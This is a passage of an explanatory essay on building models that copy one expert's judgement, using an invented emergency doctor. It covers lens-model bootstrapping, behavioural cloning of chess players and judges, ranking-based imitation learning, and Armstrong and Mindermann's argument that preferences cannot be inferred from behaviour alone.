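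The linear copy gives the doctor's weighted sum without her remainder. Its covariance with the outcome is G·Re·Rs. Dividing this by the copy's standard deviation, Rs, gives the correlation G·Re, which is the copy's accuracy. This accuracy no longer depends on the doctor's consistency, except that the builder needs more data to find an inconsistent doctor's weights.

Suppose that for the doctor G is 0.9, Re is 0.7 and Rs is 0.75. (This Rs matches the figures above, since 144 is 0.75² times 256.) The copy's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The doctor's accuracy is 0.63 × 0.75 plus about 0.47 × C, or about 0.47 + 0.47 × C. If C is 0.1, her accuracy is 0.52, well below the copy's. If C is 0.5, her accuracy is 0.71, clearly above the copy's. They are equally accurate when C is about a third.

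If the doctor's remainder were all noise, C would be about zero, because noise is unrelated to how the patient fares. A C of 0.5 means that when she goes above the formula, the patient usually turns out to be sicker than the recorded cues suggested. She has either noticed something that wasn't recorded or combined the cues in a way that a sum can't reproduce. A builder needs outcomes to estimate C, and without them can't know whether the remainder is all noise or partly valid judgement.

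Researchers sometimes call Rs the person's consistency. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) defines it both as the reliability of her judgements and as their correlation with the cues. These are the same only if a weighted sum of the recorded cues captures everything she does consistently, which it doesn't for the invented doctor. All but 64 of her variance of 256 would recur on a retest, so her retest correlation is 192/256, or 0.75. A copy of everything she does consistently would correlate with her scores at √0.75, or 0.87, while the linear copy correlates with them at 0.75.

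A copy that removed only her noise would have her accuracy divided by 0.87. If C is 0.1, this is 0.60, and the linear copy scores 0.63. So about 0.08 of the linear copy's 0.11 gain over her comes from removing noise, and about 0.03 comes from dropping things she does consistently that hardly help her predictions. Some of these may be mistakes, but others may be values she would want to keep, such as giving priority to people who are frightened. If C is 0.5, a copy that removed only noise would reach 0.82, and the linear copy drops much of what makes her accurate.

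All these figures are correlations, which don't change if someone adds 6 points to every score. So if the hospital admits by a cut-off, the builder also needs the mean squared error or the average gap between scores and outcomes.

### How much accuracy the copies have gained

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) is the largest collection of results, with lens model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes, while the average accuracy of their linear copies, G·Re, was 0.64. The average C was only 0.05, so in most of these tasks the copies lost little accuracy by ignoring the remainder.

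Most of the tasks were unlike the work of a doctor, who is an expert and finds her own cues when she examines a patient. Of all the tasks, 208 took place in laboratories and 200 involved novices. The copies gained 0.11 among novices but 0.01 in the 27 tasks with experts. Experts had an average C of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, which suggests that the experts were using something the formulas left out. When people had to find or assess the cues themselves, C was higher and the gain was smaller (0.05 instead of 0.10) than when the experimenter gave them the values.

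Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, chose tasks closer to working life and left out studies in which people received feedback or could learn as they went. This left 35 studies with 52 tasks. The copies were more accurate than the people in 42 of the tasks. The average gain was 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the range of uncertainty for experts included zero.

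Kaufmann and Wittmann then repeated the analysis on 31 of the studies, using estimates from the 2013 paper that were corrected for measurement error and similar flaws. The average gain rose to 0.23, and experts now appeared to benefit slightly more than novices.

| Average gain in correlation | All tasks | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Kaufmann and Wittmann, uncorrected | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
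| Kaufmann and Wittmann, corrected | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The corrected figures estimate what the studies would have found with perfect measurements. A hospital's measurements are imperfect, so the uncorrected figures are probably a better guide to what someone building such a model would see, and they give little reason to expect much from copying an expert in this way. The uncorrected gain for medical tasks as a group was about zero, though results varied by task. The copies scored 0.07 higher than nine nuclear medicine physicians who assessed coronary artery disease, and 0.05 higher than 123 hospital doctors who estimated how well intensive care patients' circulation was working. They scored 0.05 lower than 40 general practitioners who were deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant.

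Some of the variation comes from how builders prepare the cues. In Libby's bankruptcy study, 77 per cent of the loan officers beat their formulas. But several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and a few extreme companies distorted the formulas' weights. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and refitted the formulas, 72 per cent of the formulas beat the officers. A doctor's cues can be just as lopsided, since a few patients have waited ten hours or more or have a temperature far outside the usual range.

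In other cases the person's rule is at fault. Armstrong describes a study of interviewers who rated more than 26,000 conscripts to the Israeli military on their probability of success. The researchers judged the ratings by whether the conscripts later deserted, went to prison or got into similar trouble. The formulas' ratings correlated with this outcome at 0.216, and the interviewers' at 0.230. The interviewers gave higher ratings for independence, which one would not expect to keep a soldier out of trouble, and the formulas raised the rating for it every time.

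Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the gain in a way that does count constant errors. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, they asked 1,440 people in the United States to forecast the average high temperature in each month of the year for three cities, one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 forecasts for each city, and compared both the curve and the forecasts with the real temperatures. People who worked unaided were wrong by 16.1 degrees Fahrenheit on average, and the curves reduced this error by 0.75 degrees. People who had first seen the temperatures of an American city of their choice were wrong by 12.7 degrees, and the curves reduced this by 0.63.

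Both reductions were around 5 per cent. They were largest for southern cities, and there was no clear gain for American ones. Replacing the curve with an average of the neighbouring months had a similar effect, so most of the improvement seems to have come from smoothing out uneven guesses. Smoothing can't correct reversed seasons, so if someone forgot that January is summer in Sydney, their smoothed guesses still had that error.

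### Equal and random weights

Even if a copy does better than the doctor, the improvement may not come from applying her expertise without her lapses. In 1974, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reanalysed four sets of data, including Goldberg's, putting the cues on a common scale and giving each the same weight. According to Armstrong, these equal weights predicted outcomes better than the weights that came from the judges. In an example Dawes gives from his own department at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later opinions of the students (though only 23 students were in that comparison). An equally weighted sum of test scores, past grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college correlated 0.48 with those opinions.

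Dawes and Corrigan also tried weights of random size, and found that they did about as well as the judges' weights if each had the right sign. Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel (2020) compared random weights with the judgements of experts who assess job candidates, and the random weights generally predicted job performance better. The accuracy of those formulas therefore did not come from the experts' sense of how much each cue matters.

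The arithmetic of weighted sums makes this less surprising. If three cues are on a common scale and each pair has a correlation of 0.3, a formula that weights them 3, 2 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with one that weights them equally. Even reversing the weights to 1, 2 and 3 gives a correlation of 0.86 with the original formula. Patients who are high on one cue tend to be high on the others, so any sensible sum puts the sickest near the top. In the lens model, this means that G is high for almost any set of weights with the right signs, and a copy with a high G and no noise will often beat a person.

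So a large part of the gain from bootstrapping probably comes from consistency alone. The expert is still useful, though. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing which features to look at and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but poor at combining them. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did predict survival.

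A builder can find out which kind of help the doctor is giving by testing three formulas on the same new patients: one with her weights, one with equal weights, and one with random weights that have the signs she would choose. If all three predict deterioration equally well, there is no evidence that her weights improve the predictions. The builder might as well use equal weights or, where there are enough outcomes, fit the weights to those. In Goldberg's data, the formula with the best weights that could be fitted to the diagnoses had a correlation of 0.46 with them, well above the 0.31 of the typical copy.

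Where the score expresses the doctor's values, the test cannot be used because there is no outcome, and equal weights are no substitute for her own. Two formulas can rank patients similarly overall but place a particular patient very differently. Suppose a patient is 1.5 standard deviations above average on the first of the three cues, average on the second and 1.5 below on the third. The formula with weights of 3, 2 and 1 ranks this patient above about three quarters of the others, and the reversed formula ranks the same patient below about three quarters of them. If the first cue is how much pain someone is in and the third is how long they have waited, the two formulas represent different views about who should be seen first. A doctor's copy could therefore have a correlation of 0.86 with her own formula and still represent a view she does not hold.

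A weighted sum may misrepresent the doctor's judgement even with exactly the right weights. Meehl pointed out that a formula fails when a case has a rare, decisive feature that the builder didn't include, such as a racehorse's broken leg. Armstrong says that no researcher has found this to be a serious problem in practice, but such features come up more often in an emergency department than at a racecourse. More commonly, the importance of one cue depends on another. The doctor may worry about a fast pulse in an old man lying still but not in a small child who is screaming, yet the sum adds the same points for both. The builder can add a term for that combination, but only if they anticipate it.

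## Training a flexible copy on one person's decisions

A neural network, which is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, can learn the combinations that a weighted sum misses. Given enough of the doctor's decisions, it can learn when a fast pulse matters, even if the builder hasn't added a term for it. But it is flexible enough to fit her mistakes in detail too.

### What cloning learns

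Suppose that besides scoring patients, the doctor decides where they wait: in the resuscitation room, in a bed with a monitor, or in the waiting room. For one group with chest pain, the right place is a monitored bed. She chooses it 45 per cent of the time, the resuscitation room 30 per cent and the waiting room 25 per cent. A second group is breathless but could safely sit in the waiting room. She sends them there 40 per cent of the time and gives them a monitored bed the other 60 per cent, because breathlessness alarms her more than it should. (These figures are invented too.)

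In behavioural cloning, the network takes in the recorded information about a patient and gives each place a probability. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, which for each past decision is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the place she chose. If the network gives the chest-pain patients her own probabilities, the average penalty is 1.07. A network that put 90 per cent on the monitored bed and 5 per cent on each of the others would be right far more often, but its average penalty would be 1.70, because the penalty is large whenever she chose one of the other two. The average penalty is always lowest when the network's probabilities equal hers, so a fully successful clone makes the same kinds of mistakes as she does, and makes them as often.

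The doctor rarely sees the same case twice, so the network can't find these probabilities by counting. It has to estimate what she would do with one patient from what she did with similar ones. The same problem arises in chess, where most positions in real games occur only once, as noted by CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind some of the research below.

### Drawing a choice or taking the likeliest

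With scores, the builder can remove noise by averaging. Places can't be averaged, so the builder usually takes the most likely choice instead. A number called the temperature allows settings between keeping the original probabilities and always taking the most likely choice. The program raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and close to zero the most likely choice gets nearly all the probability.

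If 70 per cent of the patients belong to the chest-pain group and 30 per cent to the breathless group, a perfect clone of the doctor sends this share of them to the right place:

| How the copy chooses | Chest pain | Breathless | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from her probabilities | 45% | 40% | 43.5% |
| Draws at a temperature of 0.5 | 57% | 31% | 49% |
| Takes the likeliest choice | 100% | 0% | 70% |

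Always taking the doctor's most likely choice raises the copy's accuracy from 43.5 to 70 per cent, but it also exaggerates her bias. The copy sends none of the breathless patients to the right place, while she sends two in five. The overall gain therefore depends on the mix of patients. If fewer than about 42 per cent were in the chest-pain group, the copy would be less accurate this way than if it chose at random according to her probabilities.

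The probabilities don't show which group the copy gets right. If anything they are misleading, because the copy is more confident about the breathless patients (60 per cent) than about the patients with chest pain (45 per cent). If a builder had the copy refer doubtful cases to a colleague, it would refer the chest pain cases, which it gets right.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a copy can outperform the people it learned from. They proved that if a copy samples its choices from the learned probabilities, it can never do better than the best of those people, because its choices are a mixture of theirs. Sampling at a low enough temperature makes the copy favour the likeliest choice, and it can then outperform them all if that choice is right often enough.

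They also covered a single imagined expert, who picks at random from all the options with some probability ρ and otherwise picks correctly. A copy of this expert at a low temperature always does better than the expert. With three places and ρ at 0.825, the expert is right 45 per cent of the time and makes each of the two errors 27.5 per cent of the time, which is close to what the doctor does with chest pain. With her breathless patients, one particular error is more common than the right answer, and no value of ρ can produce that. So the proof applies to a person whose errors are all noise, but it doesn't show how many real people are like that.

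### Copies of many players at once

Researchers have tested these ideas mostly in chess, where huge numbers of people's decisions are recorded and computer programs can evaluate each one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced nine models called Maia, trained on games from the online platform Lichess. Lichess rates players by strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three quarters of the time. Each Maia learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. Given a position, it predicts the most likely move without calculating ahead.

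The Maia models matched 51 to 53 per cent of the moves of players rated near the band they were trained on, while ordinary chess engines matched at most 46 per cent. Maia also predicted bad moves, including serious blunders, better than the engine Leela did. Most of the models best predicted players slightly stronger than those they had learned from, as expected if the most likely move leaves out some of the players' mistakes.

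The 2020 paper gives no playing strengths, but the Maia team says in Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each model plays above the level of its training games. They compare playing the 1100 model to playing a committee of 1100-rated players who average out each other's individual mistakes. Lichess has listed this model at 1510 for rapid games, and *ChessArena* (2025) puts it at roughly 1600. However, Lichess has also listed the 1900 model at 1751, below the players it copies. These figures are rough because a program's rating depends on who chooses to play it. The 1900 model may also miss things that strong players find by calculating ahead, and these errors may outweigh the benefit of averaging out individual mistakes.

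Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of temperature by training three networks on Lichess games, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each network played 300 games against the engine Stockfish at several temperatures. At temperatures near zero, the 1000 and 1300 networks reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions but a large difference in a few. It raised the 1000 network's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment.

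The 1500 network did not surpass its players at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games varied less from player to player in the same position. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated one, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one in more than noise. Noise may therefore explain much of the gap between a beginner and an average player, while competence or bias may explain more of the gap between an average player and a strong one. The doctor is an expert, so this is discouraging for a builder who hopes to improve on her by removing noise alone.

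All these models average over thousands of people. In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show how much this averaging can matter. They invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who each wrote paragraphs based on a mix of true and false beliefs about it. A language model trained on paragraphs from 100 experts, each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to that of the experts.

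Each of these experts held a fixed set of false beliefs across all paragraphs, so their errors were biases. The errors cancelled out only because the false beliefs differed between experts. A perfect copy of any one expert would have been right 20 per cent of the time at every temperature. Training on a single doctor's decisions can average out errors that vary from one occasion to the next, but not errors she makes every time.

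Even a crowd doesn't remove errors that its members share. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often have the same misconceptions. In chess, *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared the moves that Maia and Leela recommended in the same positions and found signs in Maia of most of the human biases it looked for. One documented bias in human players is a preference for advancing pieces over retreating them.

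### Copies of one player

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020, presented at a conference in 2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues made a copy of each of 400 Lichess players by training the 1900 Maia further on that player's games. The copies were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate at predicting their player's new moves than the best general Maia for that player. They also beat Maia in positions that had never come up in training, so they had not just memorised the players' favourite openings.

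The researchers then used the copies to identify an unknown member of the group from 100 games, by checking which copy predicted the moves best. This picked out the right person 98.3 per cent of the time. When they used only the blunders, meaning moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, the figure was 98.9 per cent. Players evidently blunder in ways of their own rather than purely at random, and a flexible copy learns those ways along with everything else. A linear formula for the same person is much less able to learn them.

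This work measured prediction but not playing strength, so it doesn't show whether a copy plays better than its original. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Mixture of Masters*. They took a network trained on general Lichess games and trained ten copies of it further, each on one grandmaster's games. On average, this raised the share of the grandmaster's moves that the network predicted from 46 to 48 per cent. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as a half, the network scored 54 per cent against Stockfish at its weakest setting before the further training, and the copies scored between 58 and 66 per cent.

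The copies improved on the network they started from. But a grandmaster would expect to beat that network in almost every game, so the copies fell far short of the people they imitated, even though they always played the most likely move. Nothing in the result suggests that they played like a grandmaster without the slips.

Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, made copies of eight elite chess players, but they needed outside help to play well enough. Each copy considers its five most likely moves, and Stockfish estimates how much worse each is than the best of the five. A move that loses the equivalent of one pawn has its probability multiplied by about 0.14 before rescaling. Hanna wanted to simulate games between the players, not to improve on their play. A builder could do the same for the doctor by having a model of patient outcomes lower the probability of her riskier choices. This would work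 only where a criterion exists, and the improvement would come from that criterion.

None of these studies compares the playing strength of an individual's copy with that of the individual, the comparison a builder would most want. An ordinary club player would be a better subject than a grandmaster, because a network can play at club level and a club player makes more slips.

The modest match rates in these studies don't by themselves show that the copies are poor. A copy with exactly the doctor's probabilities would match her actual choices about 50 per cent of the time if it always chose the likeliest option. If it instead drew at random from those probabilities, its choices would vary just as hers do, but they would match hers only 40 per cent of the time. *UniMaia* (2026), another model of human chess, reports both types of score and finds that they generally rise with players' ratings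 because stronger players are more consistent.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, argue that match rates penalise natural variation. Their copies of 16 champions matched 45.5 per cent of the champions' moves, compared with 45.0 per cent for the general model. Letting the copies search ahead lowered their match rate to 26.3 per cent but brought their overall pattern of moves closer to the champions', according to a separate measure. The researchers caution that the search may have improved this measure merely by smoothing out the pattern.

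### Predicted judges

The best-known test outside games concerns bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, who also worked on Maia, and other colleagues studied several hundred thousand cases in New York City. Judges there decide whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail, and are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant won't return to court. The researchers trained one flexible model to predict whether defendants would return and another to predict the judges' decisions.

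They could see who came back to court only among the defendants whom judges had released. But cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They therefore started with the people whom the most lenient judges released, worked out which of them each model would jail next, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

The predicted judge did better than the real judges, although it saw only the file. Other influences on the judges, such as their mood or the defendant's appearance, seem on balance to have made their predictions worse. The model that predicted the outcome directly did better still, because the predicted judge reproduced the judges' consistent errors.

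The result supports the hope that a model can improve on people by copying them. But the predicted judge learned from many judges' decisions, so some of its advantage may come from averaging across judges rather than across one judge's good and bad days. And if judges care about things other than the risk of flight, such as whether a defendant would lose a job, some of their apparent errors may reflect their values.

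### Giving more weight to better decisions

Cloning treats all of the doctor's decisions as equally good examples. If the builder has some indication which are better, the simplest remedy is to multiply each decision's penalty by a weight, or to leave out the doubtful decisions. Suppose she wrongly gives breathless patients a monitored bed 48 per cent of the time when she is rested and 96 per cent of the time when she is tired, and that she is tired on a quarter of shifts. Her overall error rate is still 60 per cent. If the builder drops the tired decisions, the waiting room becomes the most likely choice, and the copy goes from always wrong to always right. But if her error rate is 52 per cent when rested and 84 per cent when tired, the copy is still always wrong after the builder drops the tired decisions.

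The Maia chess researchers used the clock in this way when they left out very fast games and moves made with less than 30 seconds remaining. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces the latest version of Maia, uses a test set with the same restriction. These filters select moves made under good conditions without anyone judging the moves, as the rested target requires.

Alternatively, the builder can keep the hurried decisions and include the conditions in the network's input. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that receives the players' clock times. It predicted moves more accurately than the latest Maia, by 1.3 percentage points overall and 4.9 points when players were almost out of time. Shuffling the clock times removed 4.3 of those 4.9 points, so most of that advantage came from the clock. However, part of the comparison with Maia covers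 positions of a kind that Maia never trained on.

A copy of the doctor could take her hours on duty as an input during training, and the builder could then set that input to a low number, as if she were rested, for every new patient. This would use all her decisions, including whatever her tired ones reveal about her competence. It would still have the problem that sicker people may arrive at night, and no one has shown that it works for doctors.

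Other methods start from a ranking. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Daniel Brown and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from sequences of actions that someone has ranked from worst to best. It looks for a reward function that gives better sequences higher totals. If two sequences have total rewards A and B, the method models the probability that the second is better as exp(B) / (exp(A) + exp(B)), and adjusts the reward function to make the given ranking as probable as possible. A program then practises until it finds behaviour with a high reward. In video games and simulated movement tasks, the trained program often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. A hospital could rank the doctor's shifts by how her patients fared, though it couldn't let a program practise on patients.

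D-REX, which Brown and two colleagues published in the same year, generates its own ranking. It clones the demonstrator, adds more and more random actions to the clone, and assumes that the noisier versions are worse. It then learns a reward function that favours whatever is lost as noise increases, and trains a program to do more of it than the demonstrator did. The assumption may be reasonable when random behaviour is much worse than the person's. But random choices also dilute the doctor's excessive concern about breathlessness, so the method could reward that concern and exaggerate it.

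ILEED, from *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and colleagues, 2022), needs neither a ranking nor outcomes. It learns from several people, estimating a shared policy and how closely each person follows it in each type of situation. It gives people less weight in situations where they often depart from that policy, so its measure of quality is agreement. If the builder pools the doctor with her colleagues, ILEED will rate her as unskilled wherever she alone sees or values something. The builder could instead treat her rested and tired shifts as two different people, but ILEED would then count the errors she makes in both states as skilled decisions, because the two sets of shifts agree on them.

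Abreu and colleagues describe a condition under which how often people contribute can serve as a label. A copy trained on two experts can beat both only if, broadly, each contributes more of the examples on which he or she is the better of the two. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, which helps a model that learns from everyone's writing. A doctor's cases aren't divided this way between the times she is rested and the times she is tired. If she is tired when she sees three quarters of the patients who have fallen at home, the copy's most likely choice for such patients will tend to be the one she makes when tired.

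### Signs that a copy has gone wrong

A network with enough adjustable numbers can memorise individual decisions. If the doctor once sent a man with a certain pulse, age and complaint to the waiting room by mistake, the network may learn to do the same with anyone who closely resembles him. A copy that has memorised decisions in this way predicts her training decisions much better than new ones. The builder can test for this more directly by training the copy only on her first answers to the cases she judged twice, then comparing it with both sets of answers. It should match both about equally well if it has learned her general rule, but if it has memorised her slips, it will reproduce them even where she didn't repeat them.

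Memorising is most likely when there are few decisions to learn from. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that personal copies needed a great deal of data:

| Games by the player | Moves matched by the nearest general Maia | Moves matched by the personal copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

When trained on 1,000 games, the personal copy did worse than a model with no data about the player, and the researchers suspect that it had overfitted to the training games. A builder can check for this by comparing how well the doctor's copy and a model of doctors in general predict her new decisions. If the general model predicts them better, the personal copy isn't ready for use.

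If a player makes 30 moves in a game, 5,000 games contain 150,000 decisions. A doctor who sees 20 patients on each of 180 shifts a year would take about 40 years to make as many. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduces the number needed. As Sogliuzzo and colleagues describe it, the method first models a set of players with many games each, then finds which of them a new player resembles and adjusts from there. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on playing in a human style, reports that this takes only about 20 games, or 600 decisions at the same rate, which the doctor would make in about two months. But where she has few recorded decisions, such a copy relies on the habits of doctors who resemble her. It may look less noisy than she is because it is partly a copy of other people. Starting from a general language model has a similar effect.

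Errors can also compound when one decision affects the next. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in 2010. Suppose a copy has a 2 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step of a 20-step task. If a mistake doesn't affect later steps, the copy makes 0.4 mistakes per task on average. But a mistake can put the copy in a situation the person never faced, where it has no examples to follow. If it then gets every remaining step wrong, the average rises to 3.7. In general, the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps.

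The grandmaster copies show that rare errors can spoil a long sequence. They produced an illegal move in 13 to 22 per cent of their games against Stockfish, and lost immediately when they did. In a game with 45 moves a side, an error rate of about one illegal move in 230 would produce a figure in this range. When Frisoni and colleagues prevented illegal moves, the average score of the five copies they tested this way rose from 64 to 77 per cent.

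A copy that gives each patient one score is less exposed to compounding errors than one that manages a patient through the night, but it is still at risk. Suppose the copy scores a man too low and he waits for three hours. By the time it scores him again, he may be sicker than anyone in the doctor's records who had waited that long, because she would have seen him earlier. Tests on her old cases can't reveal this, because her own decisions produced all of them. The builder has to run the copy through whole shifts, in a simulation or with a doctor in charge, and check whether its decisions get worse during a shift. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the copy runs, the person says what she would have done in the situations it reached, and the builder adds her answers to the training data.

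## Why choices alone do not reveal which of them are mistakes

A clone of the doctor repeats her mistakes, and the methods for improving on it all needed something besides her decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumed planner. In symbols,

π = p(R)

where π is her policy, R is her reward function and p is the planner. The builder can estimate π from her records, but can't work back from π to R without knowing p.

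### Three doctors who make the same decisions

Suppose the records show that the doctor admits patients under 80 when their chance of getting worse within a day is above 10 per cent, but patients over 80 only when it is above 15 per cent. These figures are invented and leave out the noise in her decisions. The 10 per cent threshold makes sense if she values treating someone in time at 100 and keeping a bed free at 10, since a 10 per cent chance of gaining 100 is worth 10. The higher threshold for older patients has at least three possible explanations.

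She may value admitting older patients less, perhaps because she prioritises people with more years ahead of them. If treating an older patient in time is worth 67 to her, the bed is worth giving up only at a risk of 15 per cent. Or she may value everyone equally but misjudge older patients' risk, for example because they complain less. If she sees only two thirds of the risk, a 15 per cent risk looks like 10 per cent to her. Or she may be following a habit from a previous hospital, where another ward took all but the sickest elderly patients.

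| Explanation | Value of treating an older patient in time | Planner | What the copy should do with an 82-year-old at 12 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 67 | weighs the risk correctly | send home, as she does |
| Misjudgement | 100 | sees two thirds of the risk | admit |
| Habit | 100 | applies an old rule of 15 per cent | admit, if she agrees that the rule is out of date |

More decisions could help the builder recognise a habit. On a quiet night, when the loss from giving up a bed is 5 instead of 10, her threshold would stay at 15 per cent if it were a habit, and halve to 7.5 per cent under either of the other two explanations. But the value she puts on treating a patient and the risk she sees affect her decisions only through their product. So as long as she estimates the risk herself, no number of ordinary shifts will let the builder separate her values from her misjudgement.

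The AI researcher Paul Christiano isolates this difficulty in his "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete list of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of the doctor only imitates her, including her mistakes. Improving on her decisions requires a model of her mistakes, to separate what should be discarded from what should be kept. Predictive accuracy can't show whether that model is right, because all three explanations in the table predict her decisions perfectly.

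Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, where people behave more or less rationally and a simple account of their errors is roughly correct. He suggests this approach can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. Predicting which patients will get worse within a day may be narrow enough, but deciding who should have the last bed probably isn't.

### Every reward function fits

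Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. (This is Stuart Armstrong; a different Armstrong wrote *Judgmental Bootstrapping*.) They assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works, so a lack of data can't be the problem. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy.

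Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. The doctor's decisions therefore don't rule out any reward function, even one that rewards her patients' deaths. Kripke's example of plus and quus raised a similar problem about what a person means.

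Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much could go wrong. The regret of a policy is the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible. For any policy the copy follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap in expected reward between the best and worst policies. That gap is the largest regret possible. Under R, the copy's regret is the best policy's expected reward minus the copy's. Under −R, which reverses every value, the best and worst policies change places, so the copy's regret is its expected reward under R minus the worst policy's. The two regrets add up to the gap, so at least one of them is half of it or more. A builder who knows nothing about the planner can't rule out R or −R.

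The proof may look like a trick, since nobody would suggest that the doctor's aims have no effect on what she does. But several other pairs of planner and reward function also fit any policy:

- The doctor is perfectly rational, and her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A copy that maximised this reward would be a clone, mistakes included.
- The doctor is perfectly anti-rational and always picks the option she values least. Her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. A copy that maximised this reward would do anything except what she does.
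- The doctor values nothing, and simply acts as she does. The copy would have nothing to aim at.

The reverse of any sensible account of her also fits her decisions. If she tries to help her patients and usually succeeds, her decisions fit equally well with the account that she tries to harm them and usually fails. A copy that adopted the second account and pursued her supposed aim competently would be dangerous.

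### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether preferring simplicity would identify the right pair. They measure something's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

The first half of their argument shows that the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the doctor's choices. Suppose the simplest pair that fits takes a program of 10,000 lines. Applying its planner to its reward function gives her policy, which takes perhaps one more line. A few more lines turn the policy into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does. The program for the perfectly rational doctor therefore needs at most about 10,010 lines, compared with 10,000 for the simplest pair. This assumes a reasonable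 programming language, in which such basic operations are short, because someone could design a language in which any chosen pair had the shortest program.

For simplicity to mislead the builder, the intended pair must also be clearly more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but leave it as a conjecture. One of their reasons is that a full account of a person's biases is very detailed. For example, Dan Ariely and two colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for each person. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what counts as irrational, both between and within cultures, and that the order of questions can change how people assess their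 own values. This suggests that choosing a reasonable pair requires information that the person's policy doesn't contain. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer people's aims from their behaviour.

These reasons show that the intended pair is complex, but every program that reproduces the doctor's decisions may be at least as complex. If her decisions come from a set of aims and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program might have to represent both. The 10,000 lines would then be the intended pair, and the absurd pairs would be slightly longer. Similarly, physicists could describe the universe with a single law that lists everything that happens, but preferring simpler laws still seems to work well for them. But this objection works only if something in the doctor's brain corresponds to a reward function and a planner.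 Christiano thinks that human decisions come from a complicated mess of interacting processes, in which case the shortest program may not contain her aims as a separate part.

Even if the objection succeeds, a preference for simple explanations can't rule out the explanation that the doctor tries to harm her patients and fails. That explanation uses the intended reward function and planner, each with a minus sign added. A program that looks for the lowest value needs no more lines than one that looks for the highest. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture.

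Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd pairs remain simple if running time counts as well as length. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the rational, anti-rational and indifferent doctors but allow mixtures of them, such as a doctor who values nothing when a patient's file number is even and wants to do exactly what she does when it is odd.

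### Strong preferences with much noise, weak ones with little

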